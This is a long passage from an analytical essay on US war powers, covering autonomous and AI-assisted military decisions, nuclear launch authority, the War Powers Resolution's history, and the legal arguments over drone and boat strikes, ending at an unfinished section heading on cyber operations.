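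The constitutional difficulty begins when an automatic reaction could start a fight. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, Deeks (2018) discusses a scenario from a *New York Times* blog in which Estonian and Russian patrols meet on the border, each with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle. The Russian robot detects the shots and reacts instantly. A human guard might have made the same mistake, but he might also have seen the soldier fall and realized the shots were an accident.

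Computer networks raise the same difficulty, because the software that blocks an intrusion is close to the software that could strike back. The main publicly known policy on offensive operations is National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which President Trump signed in 2018. President Obama's earlier directive had required several agencies to review significant offensive operations, which often went up to the president. NSPM-13 is classified, but Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech that it lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defence for time-sensitive operations.

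That is pre-delegation from one person to another. It saves the weeks or months that a dispute among agencies can take, and officials' public statements about it do not suggest that software may decide to attack. Offensive operations also tend to need long preparation, because someone must get into a foreign network before anyone can damage it. So while NSPM-13 is good evidence that presidents want faster cyber operations, it is weak evidence that those operations already happen in milliseconds.

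The memorandum's current status is hard to establish from outside the government. Press reports in 2022 described a revision under President Biden that left most of the Pentagon's authority in place. The memorandum seems to have remained the basis for military cyber operations after that, but its text is classified, so a later change might not be public either.

Congress contributed to this by passing an annual defence law in the summer of 2018 that allowed the military to act in foreign cyberspace against systematic cyberattack campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Yet members of the House Armed Services Committee then spent months asking to read NSPM-13 itself, and in December 2019 Congress put that demand into another defence law. A separate statute requires notice to Congress of some cyber operations after they happen.

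Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, had already asked what happens when cyber operations become autonomous. Her later paper "Delegating War Initiation to Machines" considers machines that replace officials instead of just speeding them up. According to UVA Law's summary, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, war could unfold so fast that nations may need machines to make split-second decisions to repel or carry out attacks. A president can let a machine repel an attack without taking much power from Congress, but letting it start one would take a great deal. Deeks wants Congress to write laws that ensure strong oversight before such systems are in use.

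### Nuclear launch

Presidents have faced a version of this problem since the 1950s, because a missile attack could require a decision before Congress could assemble. A ballistic missile fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast perhaps 10 or 15. After satellites and radars detect the launch and officers assess the warning, the president might have 10 minutes or less to decide whether to fire the American land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them.

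The president alone may order the use of nuclear weapons. Neither Congress nor the secretary of defence has to agree, and the arrangement rests more on long practice and the commander-in-chief power than on any specific statute. In the late 1950s even waiting for the president seemed too slow, and President Eisenhower approved instructions that allowed certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and they could not reach him in time. The public got documentary proof of this pre-delegation only in the late 1990s.

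People have still kept some room for judgement within those minutes. On November 9, 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, so they called off the alert. They could do this because they had a second, independent source of information. The reviewers of the Minab target apparently had no such source in front of them.

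The short warning time explains much less of the president's authority than it seems to, because it applies only when an enemy has already fired. The president has the same sole authority to use nuclear weapons first, at a chosen time, with no missile in the air. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly proposed a law that would bar a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war. Congress has not passed it, although missile flight times did not prevent it from doing so.

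Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, draws a more radical conclusion in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argues that the United States must get rid of weapons that can kill many millions of people on one person's order, because the weapons themselves nullify Congress's power to declare war, whoever is president. A declaration requires a legislature to hear the case for a war and persuade itself. In her view, a country that keeps such weapons ready for use within minutes has ensured that this will not happen.

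Congress funded every one of these weapons, year after year, knowing what they were for, but in doing so it consented only to owning them. No member who voted for a submarine in 1985 was judging whether to destroy a particular country in 2026. "Nullify" still overstates the legal position, because Congress could forbid a first strike tomorrow. It describes the practical position more accurately, since a president who ignored that law could probably finish the war before anyone enforced it, unless officers refused the order. Scarry's argument is therefore stronger for a president who breaks the law than for one who only acts quickly.

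### Moving the decision to an earlier stage

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Scarry also makes one of the better arguments against despair about speed, which is that urgent action need not be thoughtless. Someone who restarts a stranger's heart acts in seconds, with no time to reason about anatomy, but doctors spent years working out the procedure and the rescuer practised it beforehand.

Machines, too, act under authority that people granted slowly, however fast the software runs. A Phalanx gun fires in an instant, but only after engineers designed it, officials bought it, Congress paid for it and a captain switched it on. In Rozenshtein's scenario, somebody at Cyber Command would have had to write the protocols that released the malware. Congress can attach conditions to the authority for such systems before the first emergency. In a post for West Point's Lieber Institute, Deeks suggested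 that autonomy may even centralise military and legal decisions, because the important choices would move from the field to headquarters and be made while the tools are developed. A committee can question a few officials in Washington far more easily than thousands of soldiers abroad.

This seems right, though incomplete, and the Minab strike supports it. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, criticised the targeting database for "long-standing deficiencies". Congress therefore had a warning about the weakness more than five years before the missile hit the school. The replacement system was years behind schedule when the war began. Members could have held hearings on it or tied money to its completion without working faster than a legislature normally does.

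One reply is that Congress often cannot see the earlier stage. Even the responsible committee had trouble obtaining the text of NSPM-13, and Eisenhower's instructions stayed secret long after he left office. These grants of authority may also be so broad that reading them would not help much. A legislator who reads that a response to "hostile activity" is allowed learns little about what will happen in a particular case. This reply is strong, but it concerns secrecy and drafting rather than speed, and it applied fully to Eisenhower's generals, who had no AI.

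AI systems that learn differ from older automatic weapons, which follow written conditions that an expert can read. A trained system learns from examples what counts as an attack, so the written authority may contain only the words "when an attack is detected", while training determines the actual rule. Nobody can be sure how the system behaves without testing it, and test results can mislead.

Suppose a system watches a million events a day, of which 10 are real attacks. It recognises 99 per cent of the attacks and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 harmless events. Each day it will flag about 9.9 real attacks and 100 harmless events, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be real. If the system only blocks connections, that error rate is a nuisance. But if Congress had authorised it to counterattack on every alarm, about ten in eleven counterattacks would hit someone who had done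 nothing.

Congress can still deal with this in advance, but it has to write a different sort of law. It can require tests under realistic conditions, set a limit on false alarms, or allow the software to block but never to strike back. Writing such a law takes more technical skill than authorising a list of weapons, and the tests have to be repeated when the system changes.

Human approval may also become a formality, which would weaken any law that relied on it. Critics quoted by Manson warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Feldstein told O'Connor that the time operators have to check a target is "exceedingly small". Software can also shape a decision before an official sees it. Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article, includes a CNN report from September about a Chinese cargo ship.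 AI-generated intelligence led the United States to believe, wrongly, that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The error came to light only after forces had moved to compel an inspection, and one source said it nearly caused a war.

That report began with unnamed sources and reached the Arabic summary at third hand, so it is weak evidence. If it is accurate, it is in some ways more worrying than a fast missile battery, because people apparently had time to move forces across the sea and still did not question the intelligence. People did approve the operation, so requiring human approval would have made no difference, but requiring someone to check the claim against an independent source might have.

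Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, and that this matters more than whether a person or a machine gave it. Congress would need such checks to write sensible conditions for the next system. Investigators have apparently finished this work for Minab. They submitted their report in April, according to an unnamed source of the Los Angeles Times, but the Pentagon had still not released the findings in late November.

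## How did presidents come to act first under the War Powers Resolution?

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 grew out of the Vietnam War. In it, Congress tried to settle in advance what a president must do after sending forces into a fight that Congress had not authorised. In 1969 the Senate had resolved that a president needed a treaty, a statute or a vote of both chambers before using forces on foreign soil. The Senate's resolution was not binding, and in 1970 President Nixon sent troops into Cambodia without asking Congress. According to the Justice Department's *Legal Assessment of the War Powers Resolution* (2022), this move gave war powers legislation its "initial impetus", and Congress took it as proof that Nixon thought he could go to war without its express approval. Nixon vetoed the 1973 bill, but Congress overrode him by 284 to 135 in the House and 75 to 18 in the Senate.

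Presidents have kept acting first despite the War Powers Resolution. Over the next 50 years, their lawyers found several ways around it. Few of these required acting quickly, and none required AI.

### What the statute requires

Section 2(c) of the *War Powers Resolution* (1973) says a president may send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, with specific authorisation by statute, or in a national emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or its armed forces. This list appears under the heading "Purpose and Policy", although it looks like a prior check. The Senate had wanted an operative list, with the resolution's reports and deadlines tied to it. *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 3*, a Government Publishing Office record of congressional procedure, describes how negotiators from the two chambers replaced the Senate's list with section 2(c). The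 negotiators also wrote that the later sections did not depend on 2(c). Members of Congress immediately disagreed over whether 2(c) limited the president's powers or only described them.

Section 3 requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. The House committee explained that consulting means asking members for advice while a decision is still pending, not just telling them what is about to happen. President Ford's administration thought it was enough to notify congressional leaders before the troops moved. President Carter did not consult Congress before the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, because the mission depended on surprise. But the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*, a history of the statute up to 2019, notes that he outlined rescue plans to the Senate majority leader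 shortly beforehand.

Section 4(a)(1) requires the 48-hour report when the president sends forces into hostilities or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. Other parts of section 4 require reports when troops equipped for combat enter a foreign country or substantially enlarge a force already there. Only a report due under 4(a)(1) starts the 60-day clock.

Section 5(b) sets the 60-day deadline. Apart from the 30 days allowed for a safe withdrawal, an operation can continue past it only if Congress declares war, authorises the operation, extends the deadline or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the United States. The last exception covers an attack too fast for Congress to respond to, so members had at least considered that possibility. For other cases, they set a schedule that gave them time to decide. If a member introduces an authorising bill by day 30, the first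 chamber's committee must normally report by day 36 and the second chamber's by day 46, and any final compromise must come to a vote by day 60.

During the Vietnam War, opponents needed a majority in Congress to stop the fighting, and many members preferred not to vote at all. Section 5(b) instead requires the president to end an unauthorised war if Congress does nothing before a deadline. Section 5(c) also lets both chambers order the forces home at any time by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto.

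Section 8(a) bars anyone from inferring authority for hostilities from a treaty or a spending law unless legislation specifically authorises the hostilities and refers to the War Powers Resolution. Presidents had used the broad Tonkin Gulf Resolution of 1964 to justify years of war in Vietnam, and members of Congress did not want a vote for soldiers' pay to be used the same way.

The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities" or make any official responsible for announcing that they have begun. A president who disagrees with Congress about what counts as hostilities, or about whether they have begun, can continue the military operation.

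### Operations that ended before the clock did

In May 1975 Cambodian patrol boats seized the American merchant ship *Mayaguez*, and President Ford sent forces to take it back. His report to Congress cited section 4(a)(1), which triggers the resolution's 60-day limit on military action, but the fighting had ended by the time he filed it, so the limit had no effect.

President Reagan landed about 1,900 soldiers and Marines in Grenada in October 1983. The House voted 403 to 23 that the resolution's 60-day clock had started, and the Senate passed a similar measure 64 to 20, but the two chambers never combined them into a law. The White House replied that no law was needed because the combat troops would be out in time. They had all left by day 51. This may be one of the clock's better results, because the administration at least planned around the deadline, though it had no bearing on the decision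 to invade.

The invasion of Panama in December 1989 met even less resistance. President George H. W. Bush sent 14,000 troops to join 13,000 already there, told congressional leaders a few hours beforehand, and withdrew the extra combat forces by day 55. Congress had adjourned in November and was not due back until late January. Section 5 lets congressional leaders ask the president to recall Congress when a hostilities report arrives during a long break, but Bush's report did not cite section 4(a)(1). The leaders probably would not have asked anyway, because the invasion was popular. In February the House passed a resolution praising Bush for acting "decisively and appropriately".

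### Keeping the clock from starting

For longer operations, presidents relied on the wording of their reports to Congress. The Congressional Research Service counted 168 reports between 1975 and March 2017, and only Ford's on the *Mayaguez* cited section 4(a)(1). In the others, presidents typically said they were reporting "consistent with" the Resolution, which informed Congress without conceding that hostilities had begun.

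This is a weak reading of the statute. The clock runs from the day a hostilities report is due, even if the president files a different kind of report or none. In practice, somebody has to insist on that date, and Congress rarely has. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Bush reported that he had sent forces to the region but did not believe hostilities were imminent. He repeated this in November, two months before the war began, just after ordering another 150,000 troops there to give him "an adequate offensive military option".

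Presidents have also counted one long conflict as many short ones. In 1987 the US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti oil tankers through the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. An Iraqi missile attack had already killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark*. Over the next year or so, an escorted tanker hit a mine, an American fighter fired at an Iranian aircraft, and US forces attacked an Iranian oil platform. The Reagan administration held that isolated incidents and defensive reactions did not add up to hostilities. If each exchange is a separate event that ends the same day, a conflict can last for years without reaching the Resolution's 60-day limit. The Senate voted 50 to 41 to set aside an amendment that would have applied the Resolution.

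In 1993 the State Department went further over Somalia, where American troops had been fighting on and off since June 5. An official told two senior Republicans that the Resolution was meant for sustained hostilities, and that no administration had thought intermittent fighting required withdrawal. The 60th day passed on August 4. Representative Benjamin Gilman said people might remember it as the day the War Powers Resolution died, and he blamed Congress for ignoring it.

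President Obama's early strikes on the Islamic State in Iraq show that the resolution's 60-day deadline can depend on whether missions are counted together or separately. On August 8, August 17, September 1 and September 8, 2014, he notified Congress of air strikes, each time describing a limited mission. A single clock that started on August 8 would have run out on October 7. If each mission had its own clock, the last would have run until November 7, and a new mission could have started another. Obama never had to say which count was right, because in September he began to rely on authorisations that Congress had passed in 2001 and 2002. His lawyers had already argued in 2011 that the bombing of Libya did not amount to hostilities, so the deadline did not apply.

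In early 2024, President Biden sent Congress letters reporting strikes on the Houthis in Yemen and describing them as self-defence against attacks on shipping. The strikes went on through the year, though Congress did not vote to authorise them.

### Kosovo and the vote for money

None of these methods quite suited Kosovo, where the bombing was daily and could not be called intermittent. NATO aircraft began bombing Yugoslavia on March 24, 1999, and President Clinton reported it two days later. The 60th day after his report was May 25. Clinton did not ask for the 30-day extension, and the bombing continued until June 10, 78 days after it began.

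Congress voted on the air campaign several times while it was under way. On April 28 the House rejected a declaration of war by 427 to 2, rejected an order to withdraw by 290 to 139, and split 213 to 213 on a resolution supporting the campaign. In May both chambers passed an emergency spending law to pay for the campaign. Clinton had asked for about $6 billion, including $3.3 billion to continue the bombing through September.

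The Office of Legal Counsel advised that this money was the authorisation section 5(b) required. It explained why in the Justice Department's *Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo* (2000), about 18 months after the war ended. The Office argued that Congress can approve a war by paying for it, because courts have often treated spending laws as approval of the executive branch's actions. It also argued that the Congress of 1973 could not take that choice away from the Congress of 1999, so section 8(a) could only guide the reading of later laws. The Office then cited the debates to show that members knew the money would last beyond the deadline. Some opponents had said so, including Representative Pete Stark, who warned that the bill would give Clinton the authority he needed to continue.

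The Office is right that no Congress can bar its successors from changing a statute, but its inference about what members meant is much weaker. Congress had put the sentence that section 8(a) asks for in the 1991 law authorising the Gulf War, yet left it out of the funding law, three weeks after the House had refused to endorse the bombing. Members also had other reasons to vote for the money. Several said they wanted to support troops already in combat, and Representative Porter Goss told the House that the debate was "not about policy" but about money. On the Office's reading, members who opposed the war could withhold consent only by refusing to pay for forces under fire, a choice that section 8(a) was meant to spare them.

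Lawfare, a website on national security law, points out that the Office never explained why the original strikes were constitutional. Members of Congress sued Clinton, but the courts held that they lacked standing.

### Chadha and the two-thirds problem

The Supreme Court had already weakened section 5(c) in a case about a deportation. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and the immigration authorities had decided to let him remain. A statute allowed either chamber of Congress to overturn such decisions, and the House overturned his. In *INS v. Chadha*, decided in June 1983, the Court held that to act with the force of law, Congress must pass a measure through both chambers and present it to the president, who may veto it. Two weeks later, the justices affirmed a ruling against a provision that allowed the two chambers to act together without the president.

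A concurrent resolution under section 5(c) never goes to the president, so it is probably invalid for the same reason. The Supreme Court has not ruled on it, and some lawyers think the reasoning in *Chadha* does not apply to war. In *Chadha*, Congress was trying to control a power it had delegated by statute, whereas a president who starts a war without authorisation is using a power that Congress says it never gave him.

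In the autumn of 1983, Congress created a fast Senate procedure for joint resolutions ordering forces home. Section 5(c), as written, lets a simple majority in each chamber end a war, but a president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

The difference mattered in 2019, when the Senate voted 54 to 46 and the House 247 to 175 to end American support for the Saudi campaign against the Houthis in Yemen. President Trump vetoed the resolution, and the Senate's 53 to 45 vote to override him fell 13 short of two thirds. The same majorities could have ordered American forces out under section 5(c) if Trump had accepted that he had sent them into hostilities and that such an order was binding.

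*Chadha* explains only part of the lag, because it left the 60-day clock in Section 5(b) intact. The clock runs without a vote, and the statute says that its other parts survive if a court strikes one down. Congress needs a veto-proof two-thirds majority to end hostilities mainly because presidents do not stop at day 60. Yet in 1980 the president's lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that Congress may, as a general matter, set a 60-day limit. Carter called the Resolution an "appropriate reduction" in presidential power, so the Congressional Research Service slightly overstates the opposition when it says that every president since 1973 has considered the Resolution an unconstitutional infringement on his authority.

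### A test for what counts as war

The clock applies after an operation begins. The Office of Legal Counsel uses a separate test to decide whether a president needs Congress's permission to begin one. Under that test, the president needs no prior vote if the operation serves an important national interest and its expected "nature, scope and duration" fall short of war in the constitutional sense.

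The Justice Department used the second part of the test to defend Clinton's 1994 deployment of troops to Haiti to restore an elected president whom the army had overthrown. The department's lawyers concluded that this was not a war, because the legitimate government had consented and they saw no risk of major or prolonged fighting or of serious casualties. In *Proposed Deployment of United States Armed Forces into Bosnia* (1995), the Office of Legal Counsel also approved sending ground troops to enforce a peace agreement, although it admitted that they would be difficult to withdraw. The House had voted 315 to 103 that no ground troops should go until Congress approved.

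The Brookings Institution's *Reference Sheet on Presidential War Powers* (2020) notes that neither part of the test is well defined. The lawyers of the president who wants to act decide how many deaths would be serious, or how many weeks prolonged. Bridgeman and Pomper, introducing *Policy Roundtable*, a discussion of the Resolution among scholars and practitioners, write that other branches rarely if ever check these lawyers' opinions.

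The test also relies on a forecast. A president may expect a short operation and get a long one, and by the time this is clear, it is too late for a prior vote. Clinton's report to Congress on Haiti gave no fixed end date, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security, which catalogues these reports. This did not contradict the lawyers, who were predicting the fighting rather than how long troops would stay, but it gave Congress little to hold him to. A military that expects to win quickly will find the test easier to pass, even if that expectation turns out to be wrong.

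### How much time did Congress have?

Presidents usually defend acting first by pointing to urgency. The dates support them in some cases but not in most.

| Operation | When American forces acted | How long it lasted | Was speed the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mayaguez*, 1975 | Two to three days after Cambodia seized the ship | About a day | Mostly |
| Hostage rescue in Iran, 1980 | 172 days after Iranians took the hostages | One night | No, secrecy was |
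| Grenada, 1983 | Six days after soldiers killed the prime minister | 51 days | Partly |
| Tanker escorts, 1987–88 | About 20 weeks after the offer to Kuwait | About 13 months, until the ceasefire | No |
| Panama, 1989 | Four days after soldiers killed a US officer, but 22 months after US prosecutors charged its ruler | 55 days | Partly |
| Haiti, 1994 | 50 days after the UN Security Council authorised force | About six months, until the UN took over | No |
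| Kosovo, 1999 | 46 days after peace talks opened | 78 days | No |
| Strikes on the Houthis, 2024 | 53 days after the Houthis seized a cargo ship | Still going at the end of the year | No |

These prominent cases do not represent all 168 reports, many of which concerned evacuations or small deployments. But the operations that left Congress no time to act were small or soon over, and the long ones gave it weeks or months. The day before the Kosovo bombing campaign began, the Senate voted 58 to 41 for a nonbinding resolution supporting air strikes.

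Clinton probably didn't ask Congress to authorize an invasion of Haiti because he might have lost the vote. In May 1994 the House voted 223 to 201 that he should certify a clear and present danger to American citizens or interests before taking military action, but it reversed itself in June. In August the Senate declared, 100 to 0, that the UN's approval was no substitute for its own. Clinton said he would welcome the support of Congress but did not need it. His better argument was that only a credible threat had persuaded Haiti's military rulers to leave, which they agreed to do when an invasion was about to start. Losing a vote in Congress would have made the threat less credible. That is a serious reason for not asking Congress, but it applies even when a crisis develops slowly.

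Congress can also move fast when it wants to. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, members and the White House negotiated an authorisation of force in about two days. The Senate passed it 98 to 0 on September 14, and the House passed it 420 to 1 that evening. American forces began fighting in Afghanistan 23 days later, so Congress was able to check the decision to go to war beforehand, even in an emergency.

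Congress passed the 2001 law quickly and made it broad. It allowed force against whoever the president decided had carried out or aided the September 11 attacks, with no end date and no list of countries. In 2014 Obama used it against the Islamic State on the grounds that the group's predecessor had worked with al-Qaeda. Congress had acted before the president did, but its law gave later presidents advance authority for wars it had never considered. If Congress had taken longer, it might have written a narrower law. Several members later tried to do that for the Islamic State, but none of their bills became law.

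### When Congress did restrain a president

Ruhl (2026) argues in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* that the Resolution now works mainly as a minimal reporting framework. This is close to true of the 60-day clock. But Congress has restrained presidents in other ways, though events usually contributed.

Congress came closest to using the Resolution as intended in Lebanon. Reagan had sent Marines there in 1982 as peacekeepers, and he filed three reports without conceding that they faced hostilities, even after two of them died in fighting in August 1983. That September Congress passed a law declaring that the Resolution's 60-day clock had started on August 29, and Reagan agreed to sign it in exchange for permission to keep the Marines there for 18 months. Congress thus established that it could start the clock itself, but only by agreeing to a much longer deadline. In October a truck bomb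 killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut. Reagan had ended the mission by the end of March 1984, with more than a year of his authority left.

Congress had more success in Somalia, where it used its control over spending. In October 1993, days after a battle in Mogadishu killed 18 American soldiers, Clinton announced that most forces would leave by March 31, 1994. Congress then wrote that date into the defence spending law and cut off money for operations after it unless he obtained further authority. Clinton had already chosen the date, so the law did not force him to leave, but it made staying longer much harder. A cut-off in a spending bill is harder to veto because the president would also be rejecting money for the rest of the armed forces. In 1999 Congress used the same method in Haiti, banning spending on a continuous military presence there after May 2000, and the troops left by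 the end of January 2000.

Obama's decision on Syria in 2013 is the clearest example of a president asking Congress before using force. On August 21 a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and Obama, who had warned Syria against using such weapons, prepared to strike. The British Parliament voted against taking part. On August 31 Obama said that he had the authority to act alone but would seek a vote in Congress. A Senate committee approved the use of force by 10 to 7, but opposition grew in both chambers and he seemed likely to lose in the House. Before either chamber held a final vote, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Obama accepted.

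President Obama had said he was ready to order the strike, but the need to win Congress's support delayed it, even though Congress never rejected it. His choice to seek that support did not bind his successor. In April 2017, within three days of another chemical attack, President Trump fired 59 missiles at a Syrian air base without asking Congress. After he struck Syria again in 2018, the Office of Legal Counsel defended that operation under its test of nature, scope and duration.

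Some scholars conclude that presidents fear the political damage from acting alone more than they fear the statute. In *After the Rubicon* (2010), the political scientist Douglas Kriner found that hearings, critical speeches and votes against a war tend to shorten it, even when they change no law. The opposition may not be the cause, since a war that goes badly will produce both angry hearings and a president who wants to leave. But in some cases opposition seems to have mattered by itself. In 1983 the House rejected a proposal to limit military trainers in El Salvador to 55 unless Reagan reported any increase as a hostilities case, and his administration kept the number at 55 anyway. In November 2018, as opposition to the war in Yemen grew in the Senate, the Trump administration stopped refuelling Saudi aircraft in flight, months before Congress passed a resolution on the war, which Trump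 vetoed.

Political risk also helps explain why both Presidents Bush obtained congressional approval before their large ground wars against Iraq, though each insisted that he did not legally need it. A president who may have to explain thousands of deaths wants Congress to share the blame. That incentive is much weaker when few Americans are at risk. No American died in combat during the Kosovo bombing, and Clinton continued it past the deadline with money that Congress provided even though it had declined to endorse the campaign.

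## Does the War Powers Resolution cover drones, cyber operations and autonomous weapons?

Over Kosovo, Yugoslav crews fired more than 700 missiles at NATO aircraft, so American pilots were in some danger even though none died in combat. A president can now order an attack that puts no American within enemy range. Whether the War Powers Resolution applies to such an attack depends on the wording of the 1973 law. Its 48-hour report and 60-day clock apply when a president has "introduced" the "United States Armed Forces" into "hostilities", or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent.

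### The words that start the clock

The War Powers Resolution's definition of introducing forces includes assigning "members" of the armed forces to accompany foreign troops, which suggests that its drafters had people in mind. Drones and malware are equipment, so a government lawyer could argue that sending an armed robot across a border does not introduce any forces. The obvious reply is that sailors launch drones and officers command them, as they do with missiles. No court has settled the question.

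The word "introduced" is hard to apply even when people are involved. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, describes an argument that forces already in an area when fighting begins were never introduced into it. It is also unclear whether the word covers a cyber operator who attacks a foreign network without leaving Maryland.

Most disputes have been about the meaning of "hostilities". The House committee that worked on the Resolution chose that word over "armed conflict" because it seemed somewhat broader. The committee wrote in its report that hostilities included a confrontation without shooting, if there was a "clear and present danger of armed conflict". Two years later, lawyers at the State and Defense Departments told Congress they understood the word to mean American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces".

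These definitions lead to opposite results for a one-sided attack. If a drone destroys a radar station whose crew cannot shoot back, there has been no exchange of fire, but there is plainly a danger of armed conflict. The House committee's view seems better evidence of what Congress meant, since it came before the vote. But members knew they were leaving the word vague. Senator Jacob Javits, one of the Resolution's main sponsors, accepted at a hearing that the word's meaning was unclear and said that the decision "would be for the President to make".

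### Libya in 2011

American forces began striking Libya on March 19, 2011, to protect civilians from Muammar Qaddafi's army under a United Nations mandate. President Obama reported this to Congress within 48 hours. In early April NATO took over, and the United States moved to a supporting role, mostly refuelling aircraft and supplying intelligence, though it still bombed air defences and fired missiles from Predator drones. By the 60th day, May 20, Congress had not voted to authorise any of this.

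In June the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, explained to the Senate why the operation could continue. Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, did not claim that the Resolution was unconstitutional. He argued that the operation was limited in four respects, which together kept it short of the "hostilities" that require withdrawal after 60 days:

- The mission was limited, because American forces were supporting an allied operation to protect civilians.
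- The exposure of American forces was limited. None had died, and they were not in active exchanges of fire.
- The risk of escalation was limited, because there were no American ground troops.
- The means were limited. American forces had dropped a tiny fraction of the munitions they used in Kosovo, where they delivered more than 23,000 weapons.

Koh said that the conclusion might have been different if any of these limits had been missing. He also denied that the theory disregarded the deaths of non-Americans. But he read the clock as mainly a protection for American troops, partly because it applies to forces "introduced" into hostilities, whereas section 5(c) lets Congress order home forces that are "engaged" in hostilities. This small difference in wording is weak support for his reading. The distinction is also awkward for Congress, since section 5(c) is the part of the Resolution that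 probably did not survive *Chadha*.

Much of Koh's evidence came from earlier administrations, which had not applied the 60-day rule in Lebanon, Grenada or Somalia even though Americans died there. So presidents had long read "hostilities" narrowly, but Congress's votes on Lebanon and Grenada show that it had not simply agreed.

The agreement of congressional leaders in 2011 was better evidence. Koh could quote the Democratic leaders of both chambers, and the Republican Speaker, John Boehner, had said on June 1 that the administration was meeting its legal obligations. Boehner changed his mind within two weeks and warned Obama that he would soon be in violation. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then approved language declaring that the operations, including the drone strikes, were hostilities. On June 24 the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the campaign and 238 to 180 against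 cutting off money for the strikes. The campaign continued until the end of October.

Koh had more difficulty with "armed conflict". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that the government accepted that its forces were in an armed conflict in Libya but denied that they were in hostilities. If the House committee was right that "hostilities" is the broader term, forces in an armed conflict must also be in hostilities. Koh (2011), in *Questions for the Record*, replied that lawyers had not generally used the international law concept of hostilities to interpret the Resolution. That may be true, but it does not explain how "hostilities" could be the narrower term when the House committee chose it for being broader. Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, thought that Koh had arguably answered a separate objection about American help to foreign forces but struggled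 with the one about armed conflict.

The administration's own Office of Legal Counsel had approved the start of the campaign, but according to the journalist Charlie Savage, it did not agree that the campaign fell short of hostilities. Obama took Koh's view instead.

### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, the United States began striking boats in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific, killing people it accused of smuggling drugs. President Trump reported the first strike on September 4, so the 60-day clock was due to run out on November 3. By November 2, the administration had disclosed 15 strikes, which killed 65 people, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*.

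A few days before the deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. An unnamed senior official gave the fullest public version of the argument in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*. The official said that, even read broadly, the Resolution was about "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". The official argued that the strikes did not "rise to the level of 'hostilities'" because they were "conducted largely by unmanned aerial vehicles launched from naval vessels in international waters" and the people on the boats were too far away to endanger any American.

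This drops most of what Koh relied on and keeps only the safety of the attackers. There was no United Nations mandate, and American forces were not supporting an ally's operation. The risk of escalation does not seem to have been small either, since they attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026.

Ingber (2024), in *The Insidious War Powers Status Quo*, had already described this process. A legal opinion lists several facts that make an operation lawful, without saying which are essential. The next opinion relies on some of those facts and omits the rest. Lawyers seldom write down advice that a president may not act, so their successors find mostly approvals to build on. Ingber was writing about the Office's separate test for "war". Under that test, a foreign government's consent was a factor in Haiti in 1994, but the lack of consent did not prevent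 strikes on Syria in 2018. The reading of "hostilities" changed in the same way between Libya and the boat strikes, and the change did not require a new kind of weapon.

Several objections in Just Security's article are strong. In 1973 Congress was also trying to stop President Nixon from bombing Cambodia, so it is hard to believe it meant the Resolution to exclude air strikes. The administration also said that it was in an armed conflict with the smugglers, so it faces Koh's difficulty in a worse form. It had reported the first strike to Congress as if the Resolution applied, then changed its position as the deadline approached.

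The article's appeal to past practice is a little weaker. Presidents reported missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Yemen in 2016, and Syria in 2017 and 2018, although few Americans were in danger. But presidents usually word such reports to concede nothing, and those strikes ended long before the 60th day, so nobody had to decide whether the clock applied.

If a foreign navy stayed outside American range and used drones to sink fishing boats off Florida every few days, no administration would publicly deny that hostilities had begun.

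The Senate had already rejected a resolution to stop the strikes, by 51 to 48, in October 2025. The senior Democrats on four House committees introduced another in September 2026. In an announcement published by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats, they put the death toll at 227 or more. If that count and the earlier one are both right, at least 162 people died after the clock should have run out. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on the strikes was still secret in the summer of 2026. Civil liberties groups were then asking a federal judge to order its release, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo* (2026).

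Speed does not explain this, because fifteen strikes in two months is about one every four days, and Congress could have voted between any two of them. Distance matters more, since the argument would apply equally to a crewed bomber flying above the range of a country's guns. The official said "largely" unmanned, so the argument does not depend on the aircraft having no pilot.

### What Congress requires for cyber operations

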